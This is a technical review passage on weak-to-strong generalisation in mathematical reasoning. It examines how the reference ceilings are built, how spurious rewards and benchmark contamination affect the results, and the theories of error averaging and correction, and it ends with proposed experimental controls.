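These results suggest that a weak teacher's solutions can sometimes be about as useful as gold data, but they are poor evidence that a student can do clearly better than its ceiling. To judge whether it can, it helps to look at how researchers made the ceilings and what happens when they make them differently.

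### What determines the height of a ceiling

Each ceiling in the work of Yang and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues comes from one training recipe, with one gold solution to each of a few thousand problems. More problems, several solutions to each problem or different training settings could raise it.

Yuan and colleagues' ceiling does not depend on how anyone wrote the gold solutions, because GRPO uses only the final answers. It still depends on the training problems and the settings. Their paper happens to include a second possible reference for each student, the copy fine-tuned on the LIMO solutions. With the LIMO copy's 70.4% as the reference, the 7B student that scored 79.0% on MATH500, for an RGR of 94%, would have a ratio of

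$$\frac{79.0 - 59.0}{70.4 - 59.0} = 175\%$$

Its lead over the LIMO copy is 43 problems, or about three standard errors. So even carefully chosen written solutions do not guarantee a high upper limit, although here they were solutions to other problems.

The amount of working shown in a gold solution also matters. When Shi and colleagues trained on bare answers instead of worked gold solutions, the ceiling on GSM8K was almost 50 points lower, although both versions were correct.

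Worked solutions can also differ in how much they spell out. Take an invented problem in the style of GSM8K. A shop buys 15 lamps for $20 each. It sells 12 of them for $35 each and the rest for $10 each. What is its profit? A terse gold solution might be:

> 12 × 35 + 3 × 10 − 15 × 20 = 150

A model might write:

> The shop paid 15 × 20 = $300 for the lamps. It sold 12 of them for 12 × 35 = $420. That left 15 − 12 = 3 lamps, which it sold for 3 × 10 = $30. In total it took in 420 + 30 = $450, so its profit was 450 − 300 = $150.

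The terse version doesn't show where the 3 comes from, and it combines three products in one step. A student trained on such solutions learns to write the same way in the test, so it has to do more of the calculation without writing it down. The longer version puts each small calculation on its own line. Many real gold solutions are fuller than this terse one, but their authors wrote them for people, who can fill in missing steps.

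### Human-written and model-written solutions

Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the datasets' own human-written solutions, and separate copies on solutions by Gemma 2 27B. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B got so few answers wrong that they used only 594 solutions of each kind. For MATH, they also had Gemma 2 27B paraphrase the human-written solutions, instructing it to keep them correct and add no new details.

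| Student and test | Human-written | Human-written, paraphrased | Model-written, correct answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 29% | – | 38% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 39% | – | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 17% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 30% | 37% | 34% | 32% |

On GSM8K, the gaps between training on human-written solutions and training on correct model-written ones are about five standard errors for Gemma 2 2B and ten for Llama 3.1 8B. If the copies trained on human-written solutions had been used as the strong ceilings, the other copies would have passed them easily, even those trained only on solutions with wrong final answers. On MATH, the differences are smaller. The six-point gain for Gemma 2 2B and the seven-point gain from paraphrasing for Gemma 2 9B are both a little over two standard errors, and the other gains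 in those rows are within sampling error. A fourth student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained little from fine-tuning on either dataset.

Chandra and colleagues attribute the advantage to familiarity. Gemma 2 2B started with a training loss of 0.86 on human-written MATH solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct solutions, and a lower loss means the text was more predictable to the model. But the deliberately flawed solutions in the same paper started at 0.59 and produced the worst student of all, so familiar text is not enough. Paraphrasing made the human-written solutions only slightly more predictable, lowering their perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) from 3.996 to 3.873. Clearer or more evenly spaced steps may have helped as much as familiar wording.

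Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried to make human-written solutions as helpful as possible. They took 50 competition problems from an online forum and asked volunteers, all experienced competition solvers, to write out their thinking in great detail. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, attempted each of the same problems 512 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution per problem. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested it on 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, another school contest, averaging the scores over 64 attempts at each problem.

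| Training solutions to the 50 problems | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, first version | 2,679 | 5.51% |
| Human-written, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.47% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model, plain instructions | 2,591 | 7.82% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model, with examples | 1,367 | 10.03% |
| QwQ's, correct answer | 3,444 | 19.29% |
| QwQ's, wrong answer | 3,303 | 21.21% |

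Training on QwQ's correct solutions gave a score almost 14 points higher than training on the first human-written version, a gap of nearly five standard errors. The human-written solutions were nearly as long, so terseness can't explain the gap. The volunteers revised their solutions three times, first adding headings for false starts, then working through special cases, and finally reordering the steps to follow the order of discovery, but no revision scored as high as the first version. Editing by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct raised the fourth version's score, and in one case more than doubled it while cutting the text by more than half.

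Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style was part of the problem, because several people wrote the solutions and 50 examples are too few to average out their differences. The experts' correct solutions brought out much less of the student's ability than a model's solutions to the same problems.

Neither experiment involved a weak teacher. Gemma 2 27B was larger than its students, and QwQ had already learned to reason at length. The teachers' solutions may have shown better methods as well as a more suitable style. In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, where no more capable model was available, training on gold solutions worked better. Llama 2 70B scored about 72% after training on them, but at most 66.64% after training on its own solutions that passed the agreement filter, a gap of about three standard errors. The filter removed many problems and let some wrong answers through,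 so this comparison is also uneven. Human-written solutions are not always worse training data, but there is no reason to expect them to give the highest possible score.

### The same students without training

A ceiling that represents the student's full ability should at least exceed the student's score with a few worked examples in its prompt. In the scores below, Meta reported the prompted GSM8K score for Llama 2 70B, and the prompted MATH score is the highest that Yang and colleagues obtained with a teacher's solutions as examples. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* gives the prompted scores for Llama 3 70B. Chandra and colleagues and Du and colleagues tested the last three models themselves.

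| Model and test | Prompted with examples, untrained | Trained on gold or expert solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 56.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, MATH | 12.6% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 83.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 42.5% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME and HMMT | 5.4% | 5.5% |

Only Llama 2 70B clearly benefited from the training. Its ceiling on GSM8K is 15 points above Meta's score and eight points above the 64.06% it reached with carefully chosen examples. On MATH, the gain is a little over two standard errors. The next three models in the table did no better than with prompting, or did worse. Yang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning Llama 3 70B added little on these two tests, which they blamed on unstable training.

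Different prompts could easily explain Llama 3 70B's 2.6-point gap on GSM8K, but the nine-point gap on MATH is harder to explain that way. Shi and colleagues do not report DeepSeek 67B's score before fine-tuning, so their paper does not allow the same check on that model.

When prompting alone matches the ceiling, a student with a PGR of 100% scores about as well as the untrained model would with a good prompt. The training can still be useful, since the student no longer needs examples in its prompt. But the PGR does not show that the weak teacher's solutions made the student better at mathematics. The best Llama 3 student on MATH has a PGR of 121%, yet its score of 35.2% is seven points below the published score for the untrained model.

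### The case for the gold-trained ceiling

The gold-trained copy is still a useful ceiling because it shares its starting model, questions and training method with the weakly supervised student. If the student falls short, the likely cause is the quality of the teacher's solutions or the loss of questions removed by a filter. A gap between the student and a prompted model or a developer's chat model would have many more possible explanations.

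The comparison is cleanest when the teacher's solutions and the gold solutions are written in the same style. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers on gold solutions to the other half of the problems, so the teachers probably picked up the dataset's style along with its methods. Shi and colleagues used chat models, which write in a different style. Their ceiling therefore differs from full weak fine-tuning in style as well as correctness, and a more helpful style could make up for some of the teacher's errors. This may be one reason why their students passed the ceiling after supervised fine-tuning while those of Yang and colleagues did not, though the two experiments also used different students and filters.

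A ceiling also doesn't have to be a true limit to rank training methods. Let *F* be the teacher's score, *C* the old reference and *C′* a new one. Changing the reference multiplies every PGR by the same factor:

$$\text{PGR}' = \text{PGR} \times \frac{C - F}{C' - F}$$

For a given teacher, student and test, the methods rank in the same order under either reference, as long as both references score above the teacher. But the choice of reference changes what 100% means, and so affects any claim that a method has recovered the student's full ability.

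### Better references

One alternative upper limit is the score that the same base model reaches with the best known training. For Llama 3 70B, that could be the score of Meta's chat version, which started from the same pretrained model. The table shows the recalculated PGR of Shi and colleagues' best student, keeping the teacher's score at 74.80% on GSM8K and 23.8% on MATH.

| Reference for Llama 3 70B | GSM8K score | PGR | MATH score | PGR |
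|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on gold solutions | 80.36% | 120.5% | 33.2% | 121.3% |
| Untrained, prompted with examples | 83.0% | 82% | 42.5% | 61% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 93.0% | 37% | 50.4% | 43% |

The recalculated figures are probably somewhat too low. Under Meta's test conditions, the teacher scored 79.6% and 30.0%, about five or six points higher than in the experiment, so the published references may have had a similar advantage. For a proper comparison, researchers would have to test all the models with the same prompts. Even then, the remaining gap would reflect the amount of training as well as the teacher's mistakes, because Llama 3 70B Instruct learned from over 10 million human-annotated examples. This reference is therefore useful for judging how much of the student's ability is still unused, but not for explaining why.

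A copy of the strong model trained on correct solutions in the teacher's style would be a better reference for isolating the effect of wrong solutions. Yang and colleagues came close to this by keeping only the teacher's solutions with correct final answers. But that filter also removes every problem the teacher failed, so the remaining training set is smaller and easier than the one used for the ceiling.

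More attempts per problem would recover many of the missing ones. Chandra and colleagues drew 64 solutions to each problem. If a teacher has a 5% chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$$

Some of these rare successes will be lucky. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma 2 27B's solutions with correct answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six, if the four must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model split the choices into three cases, counted three ways in each and added them to get 9. It counted some choices twice and missed others, but 9 is the right answer, because there are ten ways to choose the other three courses and only one of them has no mathematics.

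Rewriting the gold solutions, as He and colleagues did for problems that their model kept failing, means the model doesn't have to reach a correct solution by luck. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the teacher could rewrite every gold solution in its own words, and researchers could check the rewrites for new errors. They would then train three copies of the student on the same problems, one with the teacher's own solutions, one with the rewritten gold solutions and one with the original gold solutions. The difference between the first two copies would show how much the teacher's mistakes hurt the student, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of style.

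The student could also do the rewriting. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies this idea to ordinary fine-tuning, using about 48,000 problems from the public NuminaMath collection. The model being trained writes ten candidate solutions per problem, and ten more in a guided stage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more of the problems than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the unguided stage but fewer in the guided one, perhaps because it was worse at following instructions. A reference built this way would depend partly on how well the student can use help, and would need the same check for flawed solutions with correct answers.

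## Where the student's extra accuracy comes from

Comparing a student with a ceiling shows how well it did, but doesn't explain how it became more accurate than the teacher whose solutions it was trained to imitate. There are three main explanations, and more than one may be true.

Elicitation means the student could already solve the problems, and training only gets it to write out its steps and finish with an answer the scoring program can read. If this explains the extra accuracy, a good prompt should help about as much as training. Training on solutions to unrelated problems, or even on wrong solutions, should also work nearly as well as training on correct ones.

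The teacher makes many different mistakes, so a student that learns what the teacher does most often avoids many of them. This effect, called error averaging, should work when the mistakes are scattered but fail when the teacher keeps making the same one.

The student can correct the teacher's isolated mistakes because it treats similar problems alike, so it can't copy such a mistake without also getting similar problems wrong. This should work when the training set includes problems the teacher solved that closely resemble the ones it failed.

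### Elicitation

Several results from the maths experiments fit elicitation, the idea that training draws out ability the student already has. Llama 2 70B scored far higher on GSM8K with four of Gemma 2B's solutions in its prompt than after training on all 7,000, so it had the ability beforehand. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained nearly as much from training only on solutions with wrong final answers as from the full set. Keeping only the correct solutions added another eight points, which seems to count against elicitation, but the filter also treats a solution that never states an answer as wrong, so it may have selected for well-finished solutions as well as correct ones.

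Reinforcement learning with uninformative rewards is a more direct test. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training, and its gains after 300 updates were as follows.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
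| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect depended heavily on the model family. Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly failed to improve or got worse with random or wrong rewards. This matches the Llama test in *Trust Functions*, where a weak teacher's unfiltered answers brought no gain.

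Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing Python code in its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, about 65% of its solutions contained code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. After training, roughly 90% or more contained code, even when the rewards were uninformative. But if the accuracy of each kind had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have lifted the overall score only from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is about eight of the 21 points gained. Even a model that always wrote code would have reached only 60.9%, so the rest of the gain needs another explanation.

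Much of the student's extra accuracy comes from the low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the developers or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the untrained model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained one. They argue that a training method should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training.

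A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports their point. Adding an irrelevant piece of text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4%, presumably percentage points, without any training. That would put the untrained model at about 69%. Yuan and colleagues measured it at 60.2% before training and 71.2% after training on all of their 1.5B teacher's solutions. With a baseline of 69%, that gain would shrink from 11 points to about 2. The student trained only on the teacher's correct solutions scored 79.0%, so it would still be ten points ahead. The 69% is probably a little high, because it comes from a prompt singled out for its large effect.

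### How random rewards could help

Under random rewards, a correct attempt is no more likely than a wrong one to get a positive advantage, so GRPO does not directly favour correct solutions. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a rule that limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping does not restrict its rise. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, such as writing code.

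Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved under random rewards with clipping switched off, and sometimes got worse with it on. They propose that random rewards do less damage to models that are already accurate. If a model makes *G* attempts at a problem and *n* are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

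With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 3 when twelve are, but it is also 3 when only four are. The loss equals the whole push towards correct solutions that accurate rewards would have given, so the expected push under random rewards is zero for every model. The formula may help explain why accurate models fluctuate less in training, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

### Test problems in Qwen2.5's training data

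The student may also have already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a test problem and asked them to complete it. One MATH500 problem is "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?" Given only the words before "2²⁴", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

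The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The Qwen model answered 2% correctly on LiveMathBench, whose problems came out after the model did. This is strong evidence that MATH500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, probably along with their solutions. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3.

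The random-reward results roughly follow the same pattern. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while correct ones added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, the uninformative and weaker rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 problems, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

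Memorisation is a special case of elicitation, in which training helps the student recall an answer instead of working it out. It makes Yuan and colleagues' MATH500 and AMC scores hard to interpret, but it can't account for all of their results. Full weak fine-tuning on the 1.5B teacher's solutions more than doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on Minerva. The model could hardly complete the text of Minerva's problems at all, so it was probably not recalling the answers.

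### Gains on problems that no model had seen

To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 operations each. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made the model collapse. They conclude that the gains on MATH500 come from contamination rather than mathematical strength.

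The test changed more than whether the model had seen the problems before. The answers are often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, and the correct reward gives partial credit for close answers. Qwen2.5-Math may also have had less unused ability at such calculations than at competition problems.

Chen and colleagues respond by testing a Llama model that had been trained on a reasoning model's solutions. Training it further with random rewards raised its MATH500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates. They take this as evidence against contamination, but note that the base model and the teacher both showed signs of MATH500 contamination. The model's solutions were limited to 8,192 tokens, so some of the gain may also have come from learning to finish within that limit.

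*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using newly generated grade-school problems and copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. At the end of its main pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. After a little further training on a more selective mixture of data, the model solved 13.5% before any rewards, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%.

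Memorised answers can't explain gains on new problems. The average effect of random rewards also varied widely across twelve copies from this later stage, from −11.8 to 26.8 points, and exceeded ten points for only three.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to reason step by step and put the answer on a final line. One copy of OLMo 2 started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. With no real problems to solve and no informative rewards, the model could hardly have learned new mathematics, so it must have become better at using what it had already learned, perhaps only by producing answers more reliably.

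These experiments use reinforcement learning, so their results don't automatically apply to a student fine-tuned on a teacher's text. But Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where worked solutions with the numbers masked helped later copies of OLMo 2 most. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations for why random rewards work. It calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

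### Averaging out errors

A student can also improve on its teacher by copying only what the teacher does most often. Suppose a teacher gets a certain problem right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A student that reproduces these frequencies is also right 40% of the time, but one that always gives the teacher's most common answer is right every time, because each wrong answer is less common than the correct one.

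In practice, the student has to estimate which answer is most likely from limited data. The table shows how often the most common answer is correct, assuming that attempts are independent and ties are broken at random. In the last column, the teacher is still right 40% of the time but makes the same mistake the other 60%.

| Basis for the student's answer | Scattered mistakes | One repeated mistake |
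|---|---|---|
| One attempt by the teacher | 40% | 40% |
| Most common of 3 attempts | 47% | 35% |
| Most common of 10 attempts | 76% | 27% |
| The teacher's exact probabilities | 100% | 0% |

When the teacher repeatedly makes the same mistake, the student loses accuracy instead of gaining it, and the more accurately it learns the teacher's habits, the worse it does.

Real teachers' mistakes fall somewhere in between. Shi and colleagues' self-consistency filter could pick out correct answers because their teacher model's wrong answers were more scattered than its right ones.

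In full weak fine-tuning, however, the student usually sees one solution per problem, so it can average only across similar problems. It might see the teacher overlook the word "twice" in one problem, add incorrectly in another and get eight similar ones right. The student's advantage is also smaller when the teacher always picks the most likely next token, as in the tests of Yang, Ma and Liu, because that already removes some of the teacher's rarer mistakes. When Shi and colleagues trained a student on final answers alone, it did no better than its teacher, so averaging didn't help.

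Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, connect averaging to how far the student departs from its teacher. Their central result, first circulated in 2025, has the form

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement} + \epsilon$$

All three quantities are averages over possible teachers and students as well as test examples. The remainder, ε, is zero when the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student.

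Suppose the right answer is 10 and two equally likely teachers predict 11 and 15. Their squared errors are 1 and 25, or 13 on average. A student that predicts the mean, 13, has a squared error of 9. The improvement of 4 equals the average squared distance between the student's prediction and the teachers' predictions. The remaining error of 9 comes from the teachers' shared mistake, since both predict too high.

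Disagreement alone doesn't make a student better. A student that predicts 100 disagrees strongly with both teachers, but ε is then large as well. The theorem also concerns numerical predictions or probabilities, which can be averaged, unlike written solutions. And a lower prediction error doesn't always mean more correct answers.

### Correction and coverage

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student could correct a teacher's errors even when it sees only one label per example. Suppose a teacher labels ten paraphrases of the same question and gets one wrong. A student that gives all ten the same label agrees with the teacher on nine if that label is right, and on at most one if it is wrong. Training favours the label with fewer disagreements, so the student learns the right answer even for the paraphrase the teacher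 got wrong.

The theory applies to each true label separately. Among the examples that have this label and that the teacher has labelled, let

- α be the share that the teacher gets wrong;
- *d* be the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher;
- *r* be the share on which the student is not robust, meaning that it gives at least one similar example (a "neighbour") a different label.

The student's error on these examples is then at most

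$$d + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

Here *c* measures expansion, or how well similarity connects the examples the teacher labelled correctly with those it labelled wrongly. Suppose the student is both right and robust on a group that makes up a fraction *p* of the correctly labelled examples. If *p* is above a threshold *q*, which must be less than ¾(1 − 2α), the group's neighbours must make up a fraction greater than *cp* of the wrongly labelled examples.

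The bound also requires a fixed set of labels, a teacher that always labels the same example the same way, and an α between 0 and ½. The share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust must also be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of the examples, *c* is 0.9, and the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with the teacher on 15%. Its error is at most

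$$0.15 + 0.2\,(1 - 1.35) = 8\%$$

Without expansion, *c* is 0 and the bound is 35%, which is the disagreement plus the teacher's error. In this example, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the student disagrees with the teacher on less than 27% of examples. This fits the result of Xu and colleagues, in which disagreement helps only if ε is small. A good student disagrees with its teacher mainly on examples the teacher gets wrong.

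A second theorem covers examples the teacher leaves unlabelled, as when a filter removes its less confident answers. If these examples have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones, a fully robust student's error on them is at most the larger of *q* and

$$\frac{d - c\alpha}{c(1 - 2\alpha)}$$

With the same α and *c* as before and *d* = 24%, this comes to 11%. Lang and colleagues call this effect coverage expansion. They also prove versions of both theorems for students that give the same label to most neighbours rather than all of them.

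One test of the theory used film reviews and a teacher that only counts the words "incredible" and "horrible". Among negative reviews, the teacher mislabelled 11% and the student at most 4% over five runs. Among positive reviews, the teacher mislabelled 33% and the student up to 35%. The estimated expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so the student corrected the teacher's errors where the theory suggested it would. On reviews that contained neither word or equal numbers of both, the student's worst error rates were 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

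Several of the theory's assumptions fail for written mathematics. The most basic difficulty is that similar problems usually have different answers. In one word problem, for example, John has 25 roommates if Bob has ten, but 29 if Bob has twelve. A student that treats these two versions alike should use the same method for both, not give the same answer. Applying the theory would therefore require labels for methods, but a written solution can mix good and bad steps. The theory also assumes that each problem has a fixed label, which is not true when teachers sample their answers.

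The theory also requires teachers to be wrong no more than half the time. Many of the teachers exceeded that limit, although the agreement filter brought the error rate on GSM8K well within the allowed range. Shi and colleagues use the theory to motivate their two training stages, which are filtering to correct errors and relabelling to extend coverage, but the theorems don't directly apply to their experiment.

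### A student with no advantage

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can improve on its teacher without any of the advantages that the usual explanations rely on, such as more parameters or better pretraining. Their teacher and student are both linear regressions with the same *p* coefficients and the same training rule. The teacher learns from noisy data, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions on *m* new inputs.

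When *m* is smaller than *p*, many sets of coefficients fit the teacher's predictions perfectly, and the training rule picks the smallest. The result is

$$\hat\beta_S = P\,\hat\beta_T$$

where the two β's are the student's and the teacher's coefficients, and *P* keeps only the part of the teacher's coefficients that the *m* inputs reveal. If that part contains relatively more of the true pattern and less of the teacher's noise, the student is more accurate. With too few inputs, the student misses the pattern. Once *m* reaches *p*, it reproduces the teacher exactly, noise included.

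The student therefore beats its teacher only when the number of labels falls within an intermediate range, which depends on the noise and the structure of the data. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which the student's advantage eventually disappeared as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

The linear regression result shows that a student can beat its teacher without any hidden ability of its own, by learning from the teacher incompletely, although a large language model fine-tuned on 7,000 solutions is very different from a linear regression. The result also suggests a test that needs little compute: training copies of the same student on random sets of 100, 500, 2,000 and 7,000 teacher solutions. If accuracy rises and then falls, the student is picking up more of the teacher's mistakes as training goes on. To separate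 the effect of the number of solutions from that of the amount of training, the test would also need a version of each copy trained for the same number of updates, whatever the size of its set.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control is to test the student before fine-tuning, with a few worked examples in its prompt. Researchers would need to give this model and the fine-tuned one the same token limit, read their answers with the same program, and choose the prompt using problems outside the test set. If the prompted model matches the fine-tuned one, elicitation is enough to explain the result. A lower score wouldn't rule out elicitation, because thousands of training examples may bring out more than a few in a prompt can.

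Another copy of the student could train on correct solutions to unrelated problems, such as geometry problems if the test is on counting. These solutions would match the teacher's in number, length and layout, so the copy would learn how to write and finish a solution but nothing about the teacher's answers to counting problems. If it does as well as the weakly supervised student, neither averaging nor correction is needed to explain the extra accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' LIMO students are a rough version of this control. The 7B one did about as well on MATH500 as the student trained on all of the 1.5B teacher's solutions, but LIMO's problems are also competition mathematics, so they are not unrelated to the test.

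To rule out recall, researchers need to test the student on problems it has not trained on. They could use a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2, and search that data for the test problems. For other models, they could write new problems or generate them automatically. Automatic generation would also make it easy to build tests of several thousand problems. Giving a model truncated questions, as Wu and colleagues did, would quickly reveal which tests it has memorised. If a student improves on MATH500 but not on new problems of the same kind and difficulty, it has probably learned to recall answers.

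These controls can isolate elicitation, but separating averaging from correction requires controlling the teacher's mistakes. Researchers could keep 40% of the solutions wrong and vary whether the mistakes are scattered or repeat the same misreading. Averaging and correction both predict a gain only when the mistakes are scattered. To distinguish them, researchers could then give the student either ten solutions to each of 700 unrelated problems or one solution to each of 7,000 problems in closely related groups. Averaging over repeated attempts would help with the unrelated problems, while correction would need the related groups.
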